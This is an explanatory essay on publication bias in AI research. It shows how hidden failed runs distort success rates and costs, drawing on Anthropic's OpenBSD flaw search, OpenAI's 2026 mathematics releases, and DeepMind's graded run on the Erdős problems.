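# Publication bias in AI research: many trials run, only the successes published

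## Publication bias and the arithmetic of repeated trials

Publication bias is the distortion of the public record that occurs when people are more likely to publish positive results. Researchers in psychology and the social sciences have worried about it since at least the 1950s. Experiments that find nothing tend to stay out of the journals, so readers overestimate how often experiments find something. In AI research, a developer can run a model thousands of times, on thousands of problems, and publish only what worked. People who see only the successes will overestimate how often the model succeeds and underestimate what a success costs. In some fields they will also come to believe false claims.

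In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash an OpenBSD machine from anywhere on the internet. Anthropic's own account, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), reports about a thousand runs on OpenBSD, at a total cost of just under $20,000. The run that found the flaw cost under $50. The blog post *What Claude Mythos Exposes About the Economics of Security* describes the discovery this way: "Found in one AI run. Compute cost: roughly $50." That is accurate, but someone who reads only the blog post can't tell that there were other runs.

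### The file drawer

The psychologist Robert Rosenthal gave the older problem its usual name in *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results* (Rosenthal, 1979), where he pictured unpublished studies lying in file drawers at the laboratory. Most experiments in psychology end in a significance test. By convention, researchers call a result significant if data at least as extreme would turn up less than 5% of the time when there is no real effect. Anything else is a null result. Suppose 100 laboratories test an effect that does not exist. About five will get a significant result by luck. If only those five publish, the journals will contain five papers that agree with one another and none of the 95 null results that would have corrected them.

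Rosenthal offered this as the extreme view of the problem, and traced the suspicion behind it to earlier writers, including Theodore Sterling in 1959. Nobody can count the unpublished studies, but Rosenthal added a way to put bounds on the damage by calculating how many hidden null results it would take to make a published finding no longer significant.

Much of the filtering happens before editors and reviewers see anything, although they usually get the blame. A 2014 study of experiments funded by the US National Science Foundation, cited in *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (Lee, 2026), found that researchers never wrote up about two-thirds of the null results. This matters for the comparison with AI because a company that announces results on its own website has no editor to please and does any filtering itself.

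Registered Reports offer one way to estimate the strength of publication bias, because reviewers judge the question and method, and the journal commits to publishing, before anyone knows the results. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports and 152 ordinary psychology articles. Results were positive for 44% of the hypotheses in the Registered Reports, compared with 96% in the ordinary articles. Part of this gap could come from different questions, since nobody assigned authors to a format at random and psychologists may well use Registered Reports for hypotheses they think are less likely to be confirmed. Scheel and her colleagues claim only that reduced bias is a plausible factor, though 52 percentage points is a lot to explain by the choice of questions alone.

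A more recent study, *It must be very hard to publish null results*, covers most of political science. Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) used a language model to read 101,475 articles published in 156 political science journals since 2010. Of the 39,820 articles that used statistics, 94% reported at least one significant result in the abstract, and 1.7% reported only null results.

Whether 1.7% is too low depends on how many null results political scientists actually get, which nobody observes. Briggs and his co-authors estimate it. They assume, generously, that three-quarters of the hypotheses that political scientists test are true. From earlier work they take a figure of 25% for statistical power, the chance that a test detects an effect that is really there. With the usual 5% rate of false alarms, the probability that a test comes out null is

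1 − (0.75 × 0.25) − (0.25 × 0.05) = 0.80.

A study with five independent tests would then get only null results about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), but only about one abstract in sixty reports only null results. Briggs and colleagues calculate that, to explain this gap, a significant result must be between ten and a hundred times as likely as a null result to reach the published record. The exact multiple depends on the assumptions, but the gap stays large across every reasonable combination they tried. Their measure misses null results that are left out of the abstract but reported later in the paper. It also doesn't separate what authors do from what journals do.

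Preregistration, in which researchers publicly commit to what they will test and how before they know the results, is associated with a somewhat more honest record. Of the 1,098 preregistered articles, 6.3% reported only null results, which is more than three times the share among the other articles but still far below one in three. This comparison doesn't show that preregistration caused the difference, since researchers who preregister may have been more willing to publish null results anyway.

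The mathematician Terence Tao has described the AI counterpart of publication bias as a "strong reporting bias against disclosing negative results". Someone who tries an AI tool on an open problem and makes no progress has little reason to report it, and a post about the failure is less likely to spread on social media than news of a success. Results are therefore filtered twice, first by what developers disclose and then by what audiences share, and even a developer who scrupulously reports failures controls only the first filter.

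### How many runs stand behind a success

A run is one independent execution of a model on one problem. An attempt is one problem tried, however many runs it took. The denominator is the total number of runs or attempts behind the published successes, including the failures, and the success rate is the number of successes divided by the denominator. The rate depends greatly on which unit is counted. A developer who does 300 runs on each of 50 problems and solves five of them once each has a success rate of 10% by attempts and 0.03% by runs.

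Let p be the probability that a single run succeeds. The run fails with probability 1 − p, and if runs are independent, k of them in a row all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The probability that at least one of the k succeeds, which AI researchers call pass@k, is whatever remains:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Success probability per run | 1 run | 10 runs | 100 runs | 300 runs | 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
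| 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |

A model that solves a problem in 1% of its runs will very probably solve it at least once in 300 runs. If the developer publishes only that solution, it looks the same from outside as the work of a model that succeeds 95% of the time and ran once. Trying many problems has the same effect as running one problem many times. A model with a 1% chance of solving each of 1,000 open problems should solve about ten of them, and an announcement that lists only those ten reads the same whether the developer tried ten problems or a thousand.

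If each run costs c and succeeds with probability p, one success takes 1/p runs on average, at an expected cost of c/p. In a July 2025 post calling for more transparent evaluation of AI, Tao gave the example of a tool that uses $1,000 worth of computing on each attempt at an Olympiad-level problem and succeeds 20% of the time. A success then costs $5,000 on average, but anyone who saw only the successful runs would put the cost at $1,000. Tao noted that the actual cost would vary a good deal. The first run has a one in five chance of succeeding, but there is also about a one in nine chance that the developer spends $10,000 on ten runs without getting a solution.

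In practice the gap can be much wider than a factor of five. Irregular, a firm that tests what AI models can do in cyberattacks, gives an example in *When Success Rates Mislead*. A leading model had to exploit a misused cryptographic scheme, and it succeeded in 1.7% of runs. The average run cost $3.81, so each success took $224 worth of runs. The successful runs themselves cost less, at $2.87 each, because a run stops when it reaches the goal, while a failing run continues until it hits its limit. A report of the successful runs alone would have understated the cost per success by a factor of 78.

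Irregular concludes that even at a success rate of 1.7%, an attacker who can retry freely needs only a few hundred dollars to succeed. Publishing the failures would have shown readers this cost, which they need to judge the threat, but it would not have made the model look harmless. The amount spent also matters for tasks that a model never solves, because readers learn almost nothing from a failure after $2 of computing but do learn something from one after $10,000.

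### When failures go together, or checking is expensive

Tao's $5,000 figure depends on the runs being independent, and he warned that the true cost could be higher if failures were correlated or if checking the output was expensive.

An extreme case shows how much independence matters. Suppose a single run still succeeds 20% of the time, but because the model always solves one problem in five and never solves the other four. Extra runs are then useless, and pass@k stays at 20% however large k gets. A developer who allows up to ten runs per problem will spend $1,000 on each problem the model can solve and $10,000 on each one it can't. That averages $8,200 per problem tried and, since only one in five is solved, $41,000 per problem solved. With independent runs and the same limit of ten, the developer would still spend an average of $5,000 per problem solved.

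Real models fall somewhere between. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, analysed a released log in which a small model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, answered each of 500 competition mathematics problems 256 times in each of five sessions. A problem's success rate hardly changed between sessions, so Tao's assumption looks close to right for a fixed model on a fixed problem, at least for a small model on this sort of mathematics. But the problems differed greatly in difficulty, and that alone makes the formula inaccurate when p is an average across problems. The model's average success rate was about 27% per run. With p = 27%, the formula gives 89% after seven runs, but the model had solved only 88% of the problems after 256.

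Bay and Yearick prove that this error is always an overestimate. When success rates vary between problems, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ with the average p is an upper bound on the share of problems solved, because the early runs solve the easy problems and leave the hard ones for later runs. In their model, the unsolved share shrinks as a power of the number of runs, k^(−α), so halving it means multiplying the total number of runs by 2^(1/α), which is four if α is one half. There may also be some problems that the model never solves, however many runs are made. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, found that real curves have a similar shape within a family of models. Moving from one share of problems solved to a higher one took roughly the same multiplication of the sampling budget for each model.

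*What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that if an evaluator makes n runs on each problem, the counts of successes do not determine pass@k for any k larger than n, even with an unlimited supply of problems. With ten runs per problem, for example, an evaluator can't distinguish a problem that the model solves once in a thousand runs from one that it never solves, and pass@k at large k depends on how many there are of each. Fitting a curve to a few runs may give a sensible guess about a thousand, but the evaluator has to assume the shape of the curve beyond n. So even an honest success rate from a modest evaluation leaves open what a very large search would find and how much of it would be wasted.

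Checking is easier to include in the calculation. If someone must check the output of every run, at a cost of v, the cost per success becomes (c + v)/p. A $500 check in Tao's example raises $5,000 to $7,500. The effect is far larger where runs are cheap. Suppose a run costs $1, an expert charges $500 to read the result, and 1% of the results are right. Each success then costs $50,100, of which all but $100 goes to the expert. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says AI drives idea generation cost to near zero*, Tao argues that AI moves the bottleneck from having ideas to verifying them. Where checking costs much more than computing, a developer who quotes only computing costs may be leaving out most of the total, even with every failed run included.

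### The OpenBSD search

Anthropic's search for flaws is useful because the company published the total along with the success. Carlini and colleagues put the software and its source code in a container with no internet access and gave the model a short prompt asking it to find a security vulnerability. The model read the code, formed a guess, ran the program to test it, and then either reported a bug or reported that there was none. To avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times, the researchers pointed each run at a different file, starting with those the model had ranked most likely to contain something interesting. Another copy of the model then filtered out trivial findings.

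Carlini and colleagues write that the $50 figure for the OpenBSD flaw "only makes sense with full hindsight", because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The whole search cost nearly $20,000, about 400 times as much, and that would be the cost of the flaw if the search had found nothing else of value. But it also produced several dozen other findings. If there were about forty, the average cost per finding was around $500. The OpenBSD flaw was the most critical of them, though, so someone who wants to find another as serious should budget closer to $20,000.

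Each of the thousand runs started from a different file, however, so one success in a thousand does not give a 0.1% success rate that can be used in the formula for pass@k. A run that starts from the right file might find the flaw half the time or one time in fifty, and the total is consistent with either. A denominator therefore needs a description of what each run attempted. The same account describes another internal test fully enough for a reader to interpret the result. The researchers made one run on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open source software, and the model gained full control of the program's execution on ten separate targets.

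Disclosure was limited here too, with good reason, since more than 99% of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had found were still unpatched and details would have helped attackers. For some of them, the company published cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints of documents it held back, so that it can later prove what it had in April. This is a good way to make an undisclosed success verifiable, but it doesn't reveal failures, because a developer can leave out a fingerprint as easily as a result. To commit itself to reporting failures, a developer would have to publish the list of targets before the runs began.

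### Checkable results and noisy results

The OpenBSD flaw is real, despite the confusion about its price. A crash is easy to confirm. Carlini and colleagues used a standard tool that detects memory errors as a program runs, and when they sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 bugs that an earlier model had found, all of them were genuine. Mathematicians can do a similar check with Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify a proof step by step. When each success passes a check like this, earlier failures don't affect whether it is true. A proof found after 10,000 failed runs is as valid as one found on the first run. Leaving out the failures distorts only what readers believe about the success rate and the cost.

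The software developer Simon Willison (2026) encountered this problem when OpenAI released ten mathematical results with Lean proofs in the summer of 2026. He thought the release was reasonably transparent, but noted that OpenAI had not reported how many problems had taken $2,000 of computing without being solved. His complaint does not cast doubt on the theorems.

When results are noisy, the failed trials are evidence about the successful ones. In Rosenthal's example, the 95 null results are the best reason to disbelieve the five positive ones, and leaving them unpublished hides that evidence. Even when an effect is real, publishing only the successes exaggerates it, because this favours studies in which luck pushed the estimate upward.

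In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioral sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues retested 274 positive claims from 164 papers, mostly with samples large enough to make detecting an effect of the original size almost certain. About 55% of the claims held up, or 49% when each paper counts once. Where they could express the effect as a correlation, the median fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the new ones. Strong selection for positive results among noisy estimates would produce this kind of shrinkage, but the drop can't be attributed to selective publication alone. Tyner and colleagues also list small samples, poor measurement and lax research practices among the usual explanations, and a replication can itself go wrong.

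Machine learning results are also noisy. Lee cites a review by Nick McGreivy and Ammar Hakim of 82 articles that used machine learning to solve the equations of fluid flow. Of these articles, 93% claimed to beat conventional numerical methods, and 79% of those claims relied on a comparison with a weak version of the conventional method. McGreivy and Hakim concluded that researchers almost never publish when machine learning loses. Readers of those articles get a wrong idea of the success rate, and may also believe that a method is better when it is not. A developer who tests many model variants and reports the highest score runs the same risk, as does an automated research system that tries hundreds of ideas and keeps the one that looks best.

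Whether a result counts as checkable depends on the check, and a large search is likely to find the check's weak points. Suppose a model produces a correct proof in one run out of 1,000, and a referee accepts every correct proof and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 100,000 runs, the referee accepts 100 correct proofs and 999 wrong ones, so more than 90% of the accepted proofs are wrong even though the referee judged 99% of the submissions correctly. If the developer publishes the accepted proofs and does not mention the rest, readers have the same problem as with Rosenthal's five laboratories.

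Choosing the most common answer across runs does not replace checking it. In the Llama log, the correct answer appeared at least once for 88% of the problems, but the model's most common answer was correct for only 45%. A polished argument doesn't help much either. In OpenAI's *AI is ready for primetime in math and theoretical physics* (2026), Tao warns that AI can write proofs that look finished but conceal the weak step, and he recommends Lean for that reason. A proof in ordinary prose that no expert has read closely should therefore be treated like a noisy result, and the number of runs behind it affects how far it should be believed. Once Lean has accepted the proof and someone has confirmed that the formal statement matches the intended problem, the number of runs matters only for the success rate and the cost.

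## OpenAI's mathematics releases of 2026 and the number of problems tried

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved a famous open problem, but did not say how many other problems the model had tried. By October the company had reported results on 372 problems and said it had tried about 4,000. When the proof checker Lean has accepted a proof, the failures matter only for estimating the success rate and the cost, and the October figures allow a rough estimate of both.

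### May: one problem from a collection

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart along a line give n − 1 pairs. A suitably scaled square grid gives n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. This grows only slightly faster than n, because C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n increases. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better than the grid, and for decades most mathematicians agreed.

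OpenAI (2026) announced on May 20 that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the proof constructs arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The Princeton mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper, in which Tim Gowers called it "a milestone in AI mathematics".

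OpenAI was evaluating the model on "a collection of Erdős problems", and the model solved this one, which nobody had singled out beforehand. The company did not disclose the size of the collection or the number of failures.

Ursula Martin, a mathematician and computer scientist at Oxford, objected to this in a New York Times interview excerpted in the blog post *Mathematicians are concerned that exploitation by the AI industry threatens the long-term* (2026). Martin co-wrote the Leiden Declaration, a June 2026 statement on AI and mathematics. She said that OpenAI had thrown a great deal of resources at the Erdős problems and "got lucky with this one", and that "We are not told about the model's failures." Siobhan Roberts, who wrote the article, counts about 1,200 Erdős problems, so OpenAI could have tried twenty problems or more than a thousand to get one success. Rodrigo Ochigame, a historian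 of computing at Leiden University who also co-wrote the declaration, complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the prompts, training data or computing used either.

OpenAI did publish one success rate. After verifying the proof, researchers there reran the company's models on the unit distance problem with varying amounts of computing and charted how often the models succeeded. A high success rate can answer part of Martin's charge by showing that the original proof was not a one-in-a-thousand accident. But OpenAI charted this problem because a model had already solved it, so the chart doesn't show how the model did on the rest of the collection, which is what Martin was asking about.

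### August: ten results for $2,000

Ten weeks later OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, which presents ten results on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. The results include a proof that non-sofic groups exist, which settled a central question in group theory, and new limits on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions. An internal version of Astra, then the company's next major model, found the arguments, and each came with a Lean proof.

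OpenAI put the cost of "the total number of tokens needed to find solutions to these problems" at about $2,000, based on what it charges developers for Sol, an existing model. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes.) Forbes, as quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Astra Solved Decades-Old Math Problems For $2,000*, took this as the cost of all ten results together. Willison took it as the most that any one result cost. The word "total" favours Forbes's reading, which gives an average of $200 per problem.

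On either reading, the figure leaves out the problems that Astra failed to solve. Noam Brown of OpenAI wrote that the company had tried other major problems without success and that, sadly, it had not solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of a short list of famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. He also said OpenAI had not spent much on any one problem. The blogger thezvi included Brown's remarks in a roundup, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Thezvi thought the results were fantastic for $2,000 but wanted to add the cost of failed attempts and some of the cost of developing Astra.

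It is less clear whether the $2,000 covers failed runs on the ten problems that Astra solved, because "needed" could mean everything spent on a problem until it was solved, or only the run that worked. The figure leaves out the manuscripts, which people prepared with the model's help, and the Lean proofs, since both came afterwards. It also applies Sol's price to another model's work.

The only figure in circulation for how many problems OpenAI tried was a rumour. In *OpenAI, updated*, the mathematician who blogs as Persiflage (2026) passed on word that the team had "tried something like 500 problems to get their 10 solutions". Persiflage did not know how good the source was and warned of confirmation bias, but thought the number was within the expected range. If it is right, OpenAI published solutions to 2% of the problems it tried. If we also assume that each of the 500 problems cost $200,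 the whole search cost $100,000, or $10,000 per published result, which is fifty times the price in the headlines.

Even then, the success rate might not be 2%. A reader replied to Persiflage that, according to other rumours, OpenAI had plenty of results it hadn't released, and the company had called the ten "a selection". If Astra solved thirty of the 500, say, and OpenAI picked the ten most interesting, the success rate was 6%. Selective publication can hide successes as well as failures, so an outsider who learns only the number of problems tried still can't work out the rate.

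Levent Alpoge, who had earlier used Anthropic's model Claude Fable to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, gave Fable the ten problems on the August list with a generic prompt and no internet access. Fable solved five within a day. The AI critic Gary Marcus cited this result and pointed out that OpenAI had run no control group, meaning it had not reported how an older model would do on the same problems. thezvi agreed that OpenAI should have given Sol the same problems and a similar budget.

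Marcus has a point about the missing comparison, but five out of ten is an unusual success rate because Fable was working on problems that another model had just solved. The set therefore included none that were out of reach for current AI. thezvi observes that people who try Fable or Sol on unsolved problems succeed less often. Henry Yuen, who proved a weaker version of one of the ten results in 2016, mentioned in his reaction that he had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem a month earlier and that it had made little progress. He would have had little reason to mention this if Astra had failed too.

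OpenAI gave a fuller account of its computing use in September, when it announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. It reported about 130 billion output tokens for that problem and, in a passage Willison quotes, about 300 billion for all the problems it attempted, which it said were the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others. The whole effort therefore used more than twice as many output tokens as the Navier–Stokes problem alone.

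### October: 372 problems out of about 4,000

On October 6 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all by an unreleased internal model. In its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised that the public repository holding the papers would also include statistics on the number of problems attempted and an estimate of the computing used. Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release in *On mass-produced math* and put the number of problems tried at 4,000, which gives a success rate of 9.3% (372/4,000).

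The successes include partial results. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), the 372 results "either resolve or make substantial progress on" open problems. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI describes 63% of the problems (about 234) as fully solved, and that the model settled special cases in another 27%. Counting only the full solutions lowers the success rate to about 5.9%.

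OpenAI writes that the average result used as much computing as roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. The computing used per success also depends on the 3,628 failed attempts. Assuming each of those also used three hours' worth, the 4,000 attempts used 12,000 hours in total, or about 32 hours for each of the 372 successes. The table applies the same assumption to stricter counts.

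| What counts as a success | Problems | Success rate by attempts | Hours of ChatGPT Pro per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any published result | 372 | 9.3% | 32 |
| Full solutions only | about 234 | 5.9% | 51 |
| Results with a complete Lean proof by October 10 | about 156 | 3.9% | 77 |

The bottom row will improve with time, because OpenAI has promised to add Lean proofs as it obtains them, and the lack of one does not mean that a result failed.

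There were 9.75 failures for each success, so if a failed attempt took f hours on average, each success required 3 + 9.75f hours in total. That is about 13 hours if f is one and about 100 if f is ten. Failures may take longer than successes, since failing runs cost more than successful ones in Irregular's cyberattack test. They may also be shorter, if a model gives up early when it finds no promising approach. Leech and colleagues guess, "very very roughly", that three hours costs between $100 and $1,000. If failures cost as much as successes, each success would cost between about $1,100 and $11,000 in total, which is still cheap for a theorem that specialists have wanted for years.

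None of these figures includes human work. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) say in *oai-math-revised* that the manuscripts are sometimes hard to understand and incomplete in their citations, and they have invited students, professors and enthusiasts to help rewrite them. For its next release, three results on October 26, OpenAI gave the work to expert "shepherds" to complete, Pearl (2026) reports in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*. If a specialist needs a week to understand and correct a paper, that time will cost far more than three hours of computing, or even 32.

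### One prompt, with exceptions

The October procedure was much simpler than the Navier–Stokes effort, in which thousands of agents had worked together. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, while Slashdot's summary puts it at "almost all". Leech and colleagues point out that an average of three hours is too short for a system on the September scale.

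The most striking exception, also one of the most important results, concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. According to the Riemann hypothesis, all the nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. In a 199-page paper, the model proved that none has a real part above 7/8, where earlier mathematicians had been able to exclude only a thin, narrowing region. OpenAI states that this result did not come from its standard procedure, and Leech and colleagues take that to mean it used far more than three hours of computing. Counting it among the 372 successes barely raises the standard procedure's 9.3% success rate, but this theorem, the best known of the set, is not evidence of what the single-prompt method can do.

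The phrase "a single prompt" describes the run that produced a result, so a developer who sent the same prompt ten times and kept the one good answer could also use it truthfully. If OpenAI made one run per problem, 9.3% is the success rate per run as well as per problem. If it made ten three-hour runs per problem, 9.3% is the share of problems solved within ten tries, and the running time per solved problem rises from 32 hours to more than 300.

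The prompts might help to settle this, but Leech and colleagues found them for only ten of the proofs. The same ten came with a summary of the model's reasoning. The ten results released in August had all included such a summary, so OpenAI was now disclosing more about how many problems it tried but explaining how it solved them for a smaller share of its results.

### Lean proofs and withdrawals

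When Leech and colleagues wrote, about 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, and the rest relied on proofs in ordinary prose. The zeta function theorem was among those with a Lean proof. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses the standard definition from Lean's mathematical library, which leaves little room for proving something other than what the paper claims.

By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others, though Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics. Even if the three withdrawn proofs all concerned different problems, removing them would lower the success rate only from 9.3% to 9.2%. The small number of errors is reassuring, but by then people had had only four days to read 722 papers.

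Errors may also spread, because some of the papers build on others. One of the most celebrated results in the release is a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in rational numbers (Hilbert's tenth problem for the rationals). The proof depends on two other new results from the same release, so a mistake in either could invalidate it. An error rate calculated by treating each paper separately would not account for this dependence.

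### How OpenAI chose the 4,000

Little is public about what the model tried, and OpenAI did not explain in its announcement how it chose the problems. Leech and colleagues call them major open problems, and the solved ones come from most broad areas of mathematics. The meaning of the 9.3% rate depends heavily on whether OpenAI took every problem from an existing list, asked mathematicians for suggestions, or first used a model to discard problems that looked hopeless. In the last case, 9.3% would be the rate among promising problems, and the true denominator would be larger than 4,000.

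The success rate depends heavily on which problems are chosen. Leech and colleagues report that the 372 include 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI models. If OpenAI tried all 500, the model had some success on 18% of them, about twice its overall rate. If OpenAI tried fewer, the rate was higher. The rate on the remaining problems was at most about 8%, with 282 successes among at least 3,500 problems.

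The model did better on the more important problems, but important problems are not necessarily harder. The AI models that ranked them may have favoured problems with a short, clean statement, which could also suit a model that works from a single prompt. Some problems stay open mainly because few people work on them. A commenter quoted by thezvi joked that an AI triumph in the commenter's field usually means beating "dan", the only person to have seriously tried the problem in the last decade.

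### How 45% and 9% can both be correct

Leech and colleagues call the 9.3% rate "insanely impressive", but note that it is lower than the 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement, linking to a September post by Elliot Glazer. They don't say in their summary which problems the 45% covers, how many there were, how they were chosen or what counted as solving one. The two rates probably don't measure the same thing, since OpenAI's models are unlikely to have become nearly five times worse at mathematics within weeks.

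The same model can solve very different shares of two problem sets if one has a higher proportion of easier problems. Suppose a model solves 60% of the easier open problems and 5% of the harder ones. Given a set of 100 problems of which 73 are easier, it should solve about 45, or 45%. Given a set of 4,000 of which 312 are easier, it should solve about 372, or 9%. A small set picked with care, perhaps because earlier models had come close on those problems, could easily have a higher proportion of easier ones. Fable's five out of ten in August is an extreme case, because AI had already solved every problem on that list.

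The definition of success could account for part of the gap. In October, including special cases and partial progress raised the rate from 5.9% to 9.3%, a factor of 1.6. That is well short of the fivefold gap, but a looser standard could raise the rate further. A strict standard can also be misleading. If the problem on the list was the Riemann hypothesis, the zeta function theorem would count as a failure, although the mathematician Frank Calegari, quoted by Leech and colleagues, calls it a very strong intermediate result that nobody imagined proving without the full hypothesis.

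More runs per problem would also raise the share solved. If every problem had the same 9.3% chance of being solved in a single run, and runs were independent, six runs would solve 1 − 0.907⁶, or 44%, of them. In practice the gain would be smaller, because open problems differ greatly in difficulty. More computation per run could have a similar effect, and the September Navier–Stokes effort showed that OpenAI was willing to use far more than three hours of ChatGPT Pro on a problem it cared about.

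Without a description of the problem set behind the 45%, it is impossible to tell how much each of the possible explanations contributed. The research organisation Epoch AI offers a partial remedy with FrontierMath: Open Problems, a collection of unsolved problems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes the collection as something of a "denominator" for AI's contributions to mathematics, since it is otherwise hard to tell how common impressive results are among problems that matter. If two models were tested on the same list under the same rules, a change from 9% to 45% would be evidence of a difference between the models.

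### What a 9% success rate means

Nine per cent is a remarkably high rate for problems of this kind. Some had been open for decades, and the model settled or advanced 372 of them with a few hours of computing each. Most of the results were general proofs. Only 78 were counterexamples, which a model can sometimes find by searching for a single object that breaks a rule. Mathematicians' own success rate on open problems is unknown because they also seldom publish their failures, but few would expect to solve one in eleven after an afternoon on each. In August, the statistician Nate Silver asked what the same resources would have achieved if spent on human mathematicians with strong incentives to pursue proofs. thezvi guessed that they would have achieved little in the short term, since good mathematicians are scarce and already work hard at it.

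For mathematics as a field, the number of results matters more than the share of attempts that succeeded. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 results could use them to do all sorts of new things, some of practical value. They could do so even if OpenAI had tried 40,000 problems to get those results.

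A mathematician deciding whether to give such a model a problem, or a funder deciding what it can replace, needs to know how often it succeeds. On a problem like those in OpenAI's set, with a similar budget, they should expect nothing publishable about nine times in ten and no full solution about 94% of the time. They could not work this out from a list of 372 theorems alone. Readers of the August list had ten impressive results and a price of $2,000, but only a rumour of how many problems OpenAI had tried. By October, OpenAI had disclosed the number tried, so readers could divide 372 by 4,000 to get the success rate.

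The success rate could also go higher than 9.3%. The zeta function theorem came from outside the standard procedure, and Brown had said in August that much more computing could be used on each problem. That would presumably solve some of the 3,628 unsolved problems, but a success rate at around three hours can't show how many. A record of the failures would help in estimating the number. Sichu Lu, another of the commenters thezvi quotes, hoped in August that OpenAI was keeping everything that went wrong, and thought it was probably more valuable to the future of mathematics than the successes. That is hard to believe now that the successes include the zeta function theorem, but a mathematician choosing what to work on next would benefit from knowing which problems the model had tried, how long it had worked on them and where it had got stuck.

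## Systematic runs over the Erdős problems with failures counted

In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran a mathematics agent on 700 problems from a public list, and later reported how many of its answers were wrong, missed the intended question or were already known. The agent's success rate was 30% or 0.6%, depending on how much checking an answer had to pass. Models have since improved so much that these rates are out of date, but the reasons most of the apparent successes were ruled out still matter.

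### A list that suits mass search

Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, including the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting Erdős's questions on a website in 2023. By August 2026 the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

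Most of the problems take a sentence or two to state, so a developer can send hundreds of them to a model with little preparation. Bloom had already done much of that work by choosing a sensible version of each question that Erdős left vague. Most come from number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models have done better than in other areas. They range from famous conjectures to questions that hardly anyone remembered, so even a fairly weak model has a chance of solving a few.

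However, a problem labeled "open" may already have a published solution. According to *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), the label means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a solution and found none. In the same work, Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke used GPT-5 to find published solutions to ten problems that the site had not marked as solved. Scientific American reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems to "solved" since October 2025, mostly through literature searches like this one. The number of problems that changed status with AI help is therefore a poor measure of how many an AI solved.

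### From 700 problems to four new results

In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) describe running Aletheia, a DeepMind agent built on the company's Gemini Deep Think model, from December 2 to 9 on the 700 problems that Bloom's site then marked as open. Aletheia's verifier, which reads a proposed solution in ordinary prose and judges whether it is correct, passed 212 answers. The researchers examined only those because they did not have enough experts to read answers to all 700 problems.

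A group of mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant topics, quickly narrowed the 212 to 27, accepting that some of their judgments might be wrong. Specialists then studied the 27 closely and consulted outside experts when an answer was correct but might not be new.

In the final grading, 137 of the 212 answers were fundamentally flawed and 12 were too ambiguous to grade, often because the question was open-ended. The other 63 were technically correct, but only 13 of them answered the question Erdős had intended. Nine of those 13 solutions were already in the literature, and the other four appeared to be new. Two of the four solved a whole problem and two solved part of one.

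| What counts as a success | Problems | Share of the 700 tried | Share of the 200 graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI verifier passed the answer | 212 | 30.3% | – |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9.0% | 31.5% |
| Answers the intended question | 13 | 1.9% | 6.5% |
| Apparently new, at least in part | 4 | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| Apparently new, whole problem | 2 | 0.3% | 1.0% |

A developer could accurately quote either 31.5% or 0.3% from this experiment. The 9.0% in the second row is close to the 9.3% for OpenAI's October release, but most of DeepMind's 63 technically correct answers had no mathematical interest. Two success rates on open problems are comparable only if the successes were checked to the same standard.

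The figures could be too low, since nobody graded the 488 answers that the verifier didn't pass, and the first human readers worked fast. The figures for novelty are more likely to be too high. Feng and colleagues call their classification an upper bound, and find it plausible that people had discovered all the remaining solutions years ago but didn't think them worth publishing.

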